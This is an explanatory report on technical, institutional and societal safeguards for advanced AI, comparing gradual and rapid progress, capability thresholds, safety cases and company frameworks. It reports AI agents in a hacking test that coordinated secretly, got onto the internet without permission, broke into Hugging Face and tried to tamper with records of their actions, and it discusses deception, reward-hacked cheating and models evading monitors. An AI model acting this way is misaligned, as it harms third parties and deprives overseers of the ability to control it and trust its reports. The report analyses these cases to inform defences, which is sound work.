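# Technical and societal safeguards for advanced AI under gradual and rapid progress

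## What the safeguards are, and what gradual and rapid progress mean

A safeguard for advanced AI is any technical, institutional or societal measure that prevents or limits severe harm from AI systems. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many, from tests that a developer runs on a model before release to treaties on how fast anyone may build new models. Safeguards take time to design, build and put into force, and the time available depends on how quickly AI improves. Informed people disagree widely about that speed. Some expect decades of fairly steady change, while others think years' worth of progress could happen within a few months.

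A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), an early survey of the field, uses a similar definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the authors checked, lists eight others. One requires only that a system do most economically valuable work at human level, while another requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047,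 but gave the same odds for the full automation of labour only by 2116.

People can misuse a capable model, for example to design a pathogen or break into computer networks. A developer can also lose control of its own system. The cause of lost control that most worries researchers is misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper by more than 20 researchers, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic, cites a case from July 2026. OpenAI had set agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to complete hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with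 records of their actions.

Power can become concentrated even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Chan and colleagues argue that checks within and between states and companies work only while no actor can think and act far more effectively than the rest. A government that automates its main functions also needs fewer people's cooperation.

Any of these dangers could arise before AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that a model well short of general intelligence may still be dangerous in hacking or biology. Several developers therefore tie their stricter protections to particular abilities.

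### Four groups of safeguard

Technical safeguards apply to the model itself and to the systems around it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, limit who can use which abilities, monitor models while they run, and protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since anyone who copies the weights can run the model. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to run certain AI systems that do AI research on air-gapped networks, meaning computers with no connection to the outside. This makes it harder for a system to escape or for a thief to steal the weights.

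Institutional checks let someone outside the development team see what is happening and act on it. They include reporting duties, audits, laws and incident response plans. One proposal would place independent auditors inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The auditors would have to be inside because much of the evidence on how far AI has taken over AI research exists only in internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before or without public release.

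Societal measures build resilience, which is society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm, whichever AI model caused it. One example is funding for medical countermeasures against AI-enabled biological threats, because a vaccine protects people equally well whether the attacker used a stolen model or a public one. Societal measures also include checks on power. For example, citizens' groups might get timely access to AI tools to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

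Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance. For example, a regulator could cap how much capabilities may rise within a given period. Chan and colleagues list such a cap among the options for policymakers, but warn that a badly drafted mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

The groups overlap in practice. A law may require an evaluation, and a cap on capability gains can't be enforced unless somebody can measure them. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey (2014) grouped proposals similarly, and *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) drew heavily on it for a list that ranges from review boards for risky research to confining the AI system.

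### Measures of speed

For people building safeguards, whether AI progress is gradual or rapid depends on how long the safeguards take to build. Progress is gradual when people can notice and respond to problems between one generation of models and the next. It is rapid when several generations arrive in the time it takes to build one new safeguard. The same pace can therefore be gradual for one safeguard and rapid for another. If, hypothetically, a new generation appeared every six months, a company could rewrite a test in three months, in time for the next model, but a law that took two years would arrive four generations after the problem that prompted it.

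The International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in January 2025, needed two extra updates before the end of that year because, according to Sarma and colleagues, AI capabilities were advancing too quickly for its annual cycle.

The older literature discusses speed as "takeoff" and measures it in other ways. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, AI that substantially exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. On his scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measured nearly the same interval but called a takeoff of months fast. Two people who both forecast a takeoff of eight months could therefore disagree about whether to call it moderate or fast. AI Impacts, a research group that studies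 the future of AI, also points out that the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines slow takeoff by economic growth, so the test needs no measure of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. "Slow" is a misleading technical term here, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by roughly 3%.

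A short essay, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, uses simple arithmetic to show how misleading the label "slow" can be. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before reaching 100%, AI output is about 1% (1/81) of human output. Over those four years, AI alone almost doubles total output, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a doubling. The test therefore classes this takeoff as slow. Yet, leaving human growth aside, AI's share of the economy climbs from 10% to 75% in three years.

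Chan and colleagues measure the pace of progress against the recent past instead. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration, driven by AI doing AI research, that compresses years of advances into months or less. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. They acknowledge that a precise way to measure such an explosion still has to be developed.

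These measures can classify the same events differently. If a laboratory's AI systems did ten years of AI research in one year, that would immediately count as an intelligence explosion. Bostrom would call it a takeoff only if the resulting systems were capable enough, and world output might hardly change until someone put them to use. For safeguards against dangerous capabilities, the measure that Chan and colleagues use is the most helpful because it bears directly on how much time is left. The evidence so far on whether such an acceleration is likely is preliminary.

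### Speed, continuity, date and spread

Arguments about "fast" AI often mix up four things, including speed and continuity. Speed is how much progress occurs in a month or a year. Continuity is whether abilities pass through intermediate levels or skip them. If AI output triples every year, progress is very fast but still continuous. A field that stands still for 20 years and then leaps overnight has progressed discontinuously, even though it was slow on average.

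Christiano expects continuous progress, with AI speeding up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and with visible effects at each step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has described a scenario in which a single project's abilities rapidly outrun the rest of the world. The disagreement is not absolute, since Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

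How sudden progress looks also depends on the test. If a task has ten independent steps and a model must get all of them right, a model that succeeds at 80% of single steps will finish the task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. The pass rate leaps even though the underlying skill improves smoothly. Sarma and colleagues cite a similar finding by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who showed that apparently sharp jumps in language models' abilities became smooth curves when they scored probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. This is somewhat reassuring about continuity, but smooth improvement can still surprise a regulator who sees only the pass rate.

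When AGI arrives does not determine how quickly AI will progress afterwards. Sarma and colleagues point out that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates research within a few years, may still be consistent with a gradual takeoff. AGI could just as well arrive late and be followed by very rapid progress.

A capability's spread through the economy is also separate from its development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in widely available products and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. The gaps can be long or short. Gains in US manufacturing productivity came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major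 effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Each policy needs a trigger suited to the problem it addresses. A government can time a retraining programme by watching the labour market, but it can't wait for visible effects before protecting against AI-designed weapons, because the danger may begin as soon as the capability exists. Such protection is hard to time when progress is fast inside laboratories but AI spreads slowly outside them, because outsiders can observe little until the developer releases something.

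### Warning time and lead time

Warning time is the time between the first reliable sign of a dangerous capability and the moment it can do severe harm. Lead time is the time it takes to design, build and put a safeguard into effect. If people start work on a safeguard only after that first sign, it works only if the warning time is longer than the lead time.

This example uses invented numbers to compare warning time with response time. A government sees a reliable sign today of a danger 30 months away at the present pace of AI progress. It can set up a test regime in 6 months or pass and enforce a law in 24. The 30 months shrink to 10 if progress runs three times as fast, and to 3 if it runs ten times as fast.

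| Pace of progress (illustrative) | Warning time | Test regime, 6 months to build | Law, 24 months to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 30 months | 24 months to spare | 6 months to spare |
| 3 times as fast | 10 months | 4 months to spare | 14 months late |
| 10 times as fast | 3 months | 3 months late | 21 months late |

In general, if *W* is the warning time at today's pace, *s* the speed-up and *L* the lead time, the safeguard arrives in time when *W*/*s* > *L*, so the speed-up must stay below *W*/*L*. That limit is a factor of 5 for the test regime (30/6) but only 1.25 for the law (30/24). A 25% acceleration, far short of any intelligence explosion, would therefore use up the law's whole margin.

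The table assumes that the new pace starts at once. If progress instead continues at today's pace for 12 months and then becomes ten times as fast, the remaining 18 months of progress take 1.8 months, and the danger arrives after 13.8 months. The test regime is ready well before then, but the law is about 10 months late. More troubling, officials who projected the current trend forward in month 11 would expect to have 19 months left when they had under 3.

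Lead times can also change. AI systems may speed up safety research and even the work of government, though manufacturing, legislation and the training of inspectors are harder to speed up. If AI progressed at ten times its present pace, the government in the example would have to legislate eight times as fast to finish by the day the danger arrived. Barrett and Baum noticed a version of this problem early on. Their list of proposals included enhancing human abilities, for instance with brain-computer interfaces, so that people could keep up with AI, but they observed that the necessary technology might not exist before the AI did.

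Each group of safeguards affects this comparison differently. Good evaluations and reporting lengthen the warning by revealing the first reliable sign earlier. Pacing lowers the speed-up. Most laws and public defences have long lead times, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. In the invented example, a legislature might do its 24 months of work before there is any warning and leave only a final step, say 2 months of work by a regulator, for after the sign appears. The law would then be in force with a month to spare even at ten times today's pace. The drawback is that the legislature must draft the law knowing less about the danger, and must do the work even if the danger never comes.

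## The view that AI will spread slowly and ordinary institutions can adapt

Some researchers doubt that the pace of capabilities is the right thing to watch. They argue that AI's benefits and harms come from its use, and that people and organisations adopt new technology slowly however fast it improves. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

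### Speed limits from invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from research to widespread use into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as a translation app. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, habits and laws adapt.

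Researchers can also invent new AI methods only so fast. They tend to concentrate on popular ideas, and a study of citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. However, Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on this, and they intend their argument to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

Innovation is slow because a product has to work reliably in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which supplied better data, but this took over two decades because developers could expand each round only as far as was safe. Much of a firm's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in every industry, or even in every firm.

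Adoption then depends on people changing how they work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Diffusion takes even longer. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

AI spreads most slowly in safety-critical uses because mistakes there can cause serious harm and are hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed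 two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

More recent figures fit this account fairly well. In answer to the same question in the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms said they used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to use AI at all. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of firms reported any effect on earnings, a share that had not risen over the year. Use is growing faster than measurable benefit, as one would expect if firms have to reorganise before they benefit from AI. However,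 these figures measure ordinary business use and provide little evidence about how soon AI could become dangerous.

### Harm depends on the setting

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that nobody can judge safety from a model alone. For example, an attacker who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password might use AI to scan social media, find people who have posted personal details, and write each of them a convincing email. Each of these tasks has innocent uses. A request to the model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, because the plan that makes the email harmful exists only in the attacker's own software.

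A developer who trains the model to refuse such requests will therefore either block many honest users or fail to stop a patient attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some value in this training because it hinders casual misuse, but they want the main defences to be elsewhere. For phishing, those defences are email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. The argument is most convincing where each step looks harmless, and weaker for requests that reveal their purpose, such as detailed help with making a known pathogen more contagious.

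Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misalignment. They argue that an organisation gives a system important powers only after it has proved reliable in less important work. An organisation would not send a robot on another errand if it stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly. Organisations can also limit what a system may do, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. In September 2025, the two went further in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, arguing that people can control AI without solving alignment and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". However, a system that behaves well only while people are testing it would also pass the early trials in less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

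### Resilience instead of restricted access

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they have no sound basis because there are no similar past events from which to calculate them. They therefore favour policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own forecasts turn out wrong. The main one is resilience, which includes early warning systems, stronger defences for critical infrastructure, more technical expertise in government and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also count a free press and fair labour markets as part of resilience, because a society may face shocks other than AI.

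Reducing uncertainty is a goal in its own right. Researchers know little about how criminals use AI, and much of the public record of AI incidents comes from news reports. Governments could fund research on criminal use and require companies to report failures. Narayanan and Kapoor would also judge every AI policy partly by how much evidence it would produce.

They want most binding rules to apply where people use AI. Aviation regulators hold AI to existing safety standards, and financial regulators added curbs on trading after automated trading apparently contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010. The self-driving car company Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo but fell behind, largely because it lost its licence. The essay leaves out military AI, where secrecy and rivalry between states make such rules harder to apply.

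Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. Examples are licences to build models and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, makes their fullest case. It argues that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly but at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable bottleneck. The main techniques are public, training costs keep falling, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep the restrictions effective, a government would have to control more and more research and software.

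They also worry about relying on a single barrier, such as restricted access, because society would have little else to protect it if someone stole a model's weights or found a cheaper way to train one. Restrictions can deprive defenders of useful tools too. For years, anyone has been able to use programs that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have benefited because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

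Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. How much a delay of a few months helps depends on how quickly defenders can use it. But Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the US government as poor at the sustained, coordinated work that resilience requires.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

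*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a practical way to plan resilience by tracing harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Controls on models act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes the available capabilities as given and acts on the other three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the damage.

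Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with phishing emails that criminals use to steal a company's secrets. The framework applies equally well to fraud, such as when a criminal uses AI to imitate a manager's voice and asks an accountant to transfer money. The company can avoid some attempts by keeping staff contact details private, and the police can deter others by making punishment more likely. Staff training and a rule requiring a second employee to approve large payments defend against the remaining attempts. If a payment goes through anyway, a bank may be able to freeze and recover the money, and insurance can cover part of the loss.

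The effects of avoidance, defence and remedies multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50,000, for a total loss of $1 million. Avoidance cuts the attempts to 750, defence halves the success rate to 1%, and remedies reduce the cost of each success to $30,000. The total loss falls to $225,000, although no single measure would have cut it by more than half. But if cheaper AI then quadruples the number of attempts, the loss climbs back to $900,000, so adaptation has to keep improving as AI does.

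Fraud is also a favourable case for adaptation, because losses are limited and money can often replace them. Much less of the harm from a deadly pandemic can be remedied, so society would have to rely almost entirely on avoidance and defence. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models and are less hostile to such controls than Narayanan and Kapoor, but they agree that these controls will weaken over time. They note that training a model with GPT-3's performance cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later a company claimed to do it for a tenth of that.

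### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Another argument for gradual change starts from the time that experiments take. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks a fast catastrophe into six conditions, where "fast" means within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs from the start or lacks it.
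3. If it lacks that knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control over something dangerous.
5. Its knowledge and control are together enough to cause a catastrophe.
6. The system or someone using it quickly misuses that ability.

Luuk mainly disputes the claim that advanced AI could acquire knowledge quickly. A brilliant system may think of a promising weapon or material at once, but it still has to find out whether the idea works. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Luuk expects major experimental advances to take months or years, however intelligent the researcher is.

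He tests the reasoning in a simulation where an agent searches for useful discoveries by trying hypotheses one at a time. In this model, the agent's intelligence, *b*, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *q* of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is *b* + (1 − *b*)*q*. When *q* is 0.1, an agent with *b* = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with *b* = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the more intelligent agent makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this ratio rises towards a limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

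In the simulated scenarios, the cleverer agent's advantage over the other ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. The time each test took mattered more. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical science, but only 9.4 when they were 100 times as fast, as in software. Luuk then made some steps wait for authorisation. In the software scenario, this cut the cleverer agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8, because an agent that wastes little time on bad ideas spends a larger share of its time waiting for approval.

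The simulation illustrates the argument but can't confirm it. Luuk assumed that intelligence doesn't shorten a test, so a limit on speed was bound to appear. The ninefold ceiling reflects the values he chose for the two agents, and he reports ceilings of 100 and 1,000 for weaker baselines. The model leaves out discovery by reasoning alone and competition between developers. The six conditions are enough for a fast catastrophe, but not every kind of catastrophe requires them. A system of modest intelligence could do great harm if it had a known recipe and the right access.

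Luuk accepts that purely digital attacks can escape the bottleneck. He advises limiting what AI systems may do and what dangerous knowledge they can reach. Operators would give each system only the access it needs, require independent approval for critical actions, and build in delays or physical keys. Developers would keep hazardous material out of training data and searchable files. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also expect slow change, recommend similar limits on permissions, but they class removing dual-use abilities from models as nonproliferation, which they generally oppose.

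### Danger before diffusion

The main objection is that a system could become dangerous inside a laboratory before anyone outside has adopted it. The developer, or a thief who copied the weights, could use it without first redesigning a factory or winning over customers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

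An essay in the Breakthrough Journal by two writers on technology and the environment takes a more relaxed view of recent incidents. The writers have long doubted predictions of environmental catastrophe. They expect AI's dangers to resemble familiar ones and worry mainly about what people will do with it. They attribute the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in to impossible tasks, training that had rewarded undetected cheating, and a poorly secured test environment with the usual safeguards switched off. They compare such tests to the test flights of a new aircraft, which helps explain why the tests push models to extremes. But these agents broke into another company's systems during the test, so the episode supports the objection even if the writers are right about its causes.

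Kapoor and Narayanan answer part of the objection in their May 2026 essay, where they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They expect gradual effects on jobs because AI spreads slowly, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. In their 2025 newsletter, they also considered AI that improves itself inside a laboratory, and argued that better technical design can't remove outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems. Other people would still control many of the limits on AI's power, such as access to money, equipment and infrastructure.

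Proponents of this view have since given self-improvement more attention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk published in July, Narayanan (2026) defended using the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, perhaps through self-improving AI. In November, after the summer's incidents, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will study the prospects of self-improvement and the bottlenecks to AI's effects. They still expect the speed of those effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they describe resilience as the most neglected defence.

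The strength of this reply depends on the outside defences. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare arguments about AI risk from podcast interviews. They found that Yann LeCun, who expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep AI manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible, agree about the present state of the technology. They differ on how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Slow adoption by businesses settles neither question. If hospitals, power grids and laboratories strengthen their defences in time, a dangerous system may find few weaknesses to exploit, but that work takes time and much of it has barely begun.

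## The view that safeguards should tighten as models cross capability thresholds

Most leading AI developers test each new model and add safeguards when its abilities reach a level they set in advance, known as a capability threshold. They do this instead of putting the strictest safeguards on every model or leaving protection to the outside world. In principle, this works at any pace of progress because the safeguards depend on what a model can do, but developers still need time to run the tests and build the safeguards.

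Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind this view in detail in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. All 30 contributors worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, at the time. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and plan for AI that performs at least as well as 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

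### Progress without large jumps

Shah and colleagues see nothing that would stop AI at human level. Supervision gets harder as a system becomes more capable than its supervisors, so they want AI to help people check other AI. They also think powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that fit today's training methods and that a developer could introduce at short notice. These measures are rougher than approaches with theoretical guarantees, but those approaches might not be ready in time.

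They also find it plausible that automated AI research will set off a runaway acceleration, which would leave people very little calendar time to notice problems and respond.

The plan depends most on the remaining assumption, approximate continuity. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. They set no limit on progress per month or year, since even very fast progress can be continuous.

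Continuous progress lets a developer learn from testing, since a mistaken assumption should show up in a slightly stronger model before it leads to severe damage. It also lets the developer prepare for the next few increases in scale and deal with more powerful systems later. A sudden jump in capabilities would remove both advantages. Shah and colleagues think developers would very likely miss some major problem if AI went in a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, though they don't believe progress is that discontinuous. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment of its own models, lists sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour among the limitations of its analysis.

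Even small steps in capability can come too quickly for staff to test models thoroughly. In 2024, Anthropic planned a full round of tests each time effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, rose fourfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a ninefold rise per year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months (12 × log 4 ÷ log 9). If progress ran ten times as fast, it would take 23 days, and staff would have far less time to test the same amount of improvement. Anthropic had already found that a three-month cycle made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

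For this reason, Shah and colleagues expect AI to take on more of the safety work if progress accelerates. AI systems might write new tests or search records of a model's behaviour for signs of trouble. The developer then has to trust the systems that do the checking. Anthropic acknowledges that AI may one day produce much of the analysis in a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it. It calls for very high standards of evidence at that point. Its August report already includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI, of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it is weak evidence that Claude itself is safe.

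### From a threat to a decision

A developer begins with a threat model, which describes a concrete way someone could use an AI system to cause severe harm. Suppose the concern is a small group with ordinary scientific training that wants to make a biological weapon. In the threat model, the developer identifies what the group couldn't do alone and where an AI system might help.

Nobody can test the real harm, so developers build evaluations from tasks that stand in for it. To make the capability threshold measurable, they choose a score at which the model could plausibly provide the missing help. Shah and colleagues suggest forecasting when a model will reach the threshold and using the forecast to decide when to start work on safeguards. Anthropic once required its tests to leave a fixed margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. It dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because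 the science of evaluation was not good enough to predict with confidence how large the margin needed to be.

If the model is clearly below the threshold, the developer adds no safeguards for that threat. Otherwise it adds technical safeguards, such as refusal training, monitoring, access limits and protection for the weights. Shah and colleagues also include preparation outside the company, such as using AI to fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. A red team, whose members act as attackers, then tries to get past the safeguards. Real attackers may put in much more effort, so the developer gives the red team advantages such as full knowledge of the defences.

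For misalignment, Shah and colleagues want a further safeguard in case training fails to produce a trustworthy model. They would limit the model's access and monitor its work, as a company would with an employee who might be a spy.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.

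### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer uses test results to argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability. This argument is fairly simple, but it no longer holds once a later model gains the capability. In a red-teamed case, the developer accepts that the model has the capability and argues that attackers can't get past the safeguards. Red teams can measure how hard that is, but Shah and colleagues say more research is needed to estimate overall risk from that difficulty.

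Anthropic's August report is an example of a case about misalignment. It contains eight main claims, some with several supporting claims. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company, and that if they do, its other protections are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

A hypothetical example shows how such claims combine. If the chance of hidden misalignment were 3% and the protections failed 40% of the time, the chance of both would be 1.2%. But the 40% must be the failure rate against models whose misalignment has already escaped detection. A model that can fool the alignment tests may also be better at evading monitoring. If the protections failed 80% of the time against such a model, the combined chance would double to 2.4%.

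In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. The earlier check matters because a review before release can't prevent an accident during training or internal testing, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and public release, with contained environments at the research stage and close monitoring once staff use a model. Partway through a training run, a developer can test the model as it stands, but it also has to argue about what the remaining training will add, and that argument again depends on continuity.

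### Three company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that ties safeguards to capabilities. The companies choose different thresholds and differ in how firmly they commit to a response when a model crosses one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025; OpenAI began a rewrite in August 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, third version, September 2025 |
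| Main thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
| Response | Company plans, plus a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Security measures, limits on deployment and a safety case before release |

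Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a model could trigger OpenAI's strictest level without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's table. Anthropic also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do. It recommends that developers across the industry provide "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. This leaves developers free to choose their methods, although Anthropic admits that they may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

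Automated research has been the hardest threshold to define. Anthropic considers a model to have crossed it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress runs at twice its normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and shows signs of accelerating further. Progress compounds, so doubling the rate of a ninefold annual rise produces an 81-fold rise (9 × 9) in a year.

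In July, Anthropic clarified how this applies if progress would otherwise be slowing. Suppose effective compute had been rising ninefold a year, would now rise only threefold without AI's help, and returns to ninefold with it. AI has then doubled the pace, because at threefold a year a ninefold rise would take two years. Anthropic still wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, since overall progress would be no faster than before. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. But AI could already be doing much of the research before that point, which matters for misalignment whatever the overall speed.

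A doubling in the pace of AI development may be close. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic's threshold instead uses the pace without significant help from AI as its baseline, so the finding doesn't show whether the company has crossed it. The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, but this account of the report relies on an AI-written summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

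### Protecting model weights

Restrictions on a model's users don't stop a thief from running a stolen copy. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Assumed resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
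| 3 | Cybercrime group or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state's hackers in a standard operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state's hackers in a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Raising a security level takes a long time because it can involve new hardware, buildings and staff procedures as well as software. Nevo and colleagues expected that protecting against the most capable attackers would need much more investment over the following years. In the meantime, AI could strengthen the attackers. If a model gave a criminal group the skills of a state agency, a company that had prepared for level 3 attackers might face attackers closer to level 4.

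The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommends roughly level 2 for its weapons and cyber thresholds, level 3 for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and level 4 for AI that can fully automate it. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 across the industry for novel chemical or biological weapons and for automated research.

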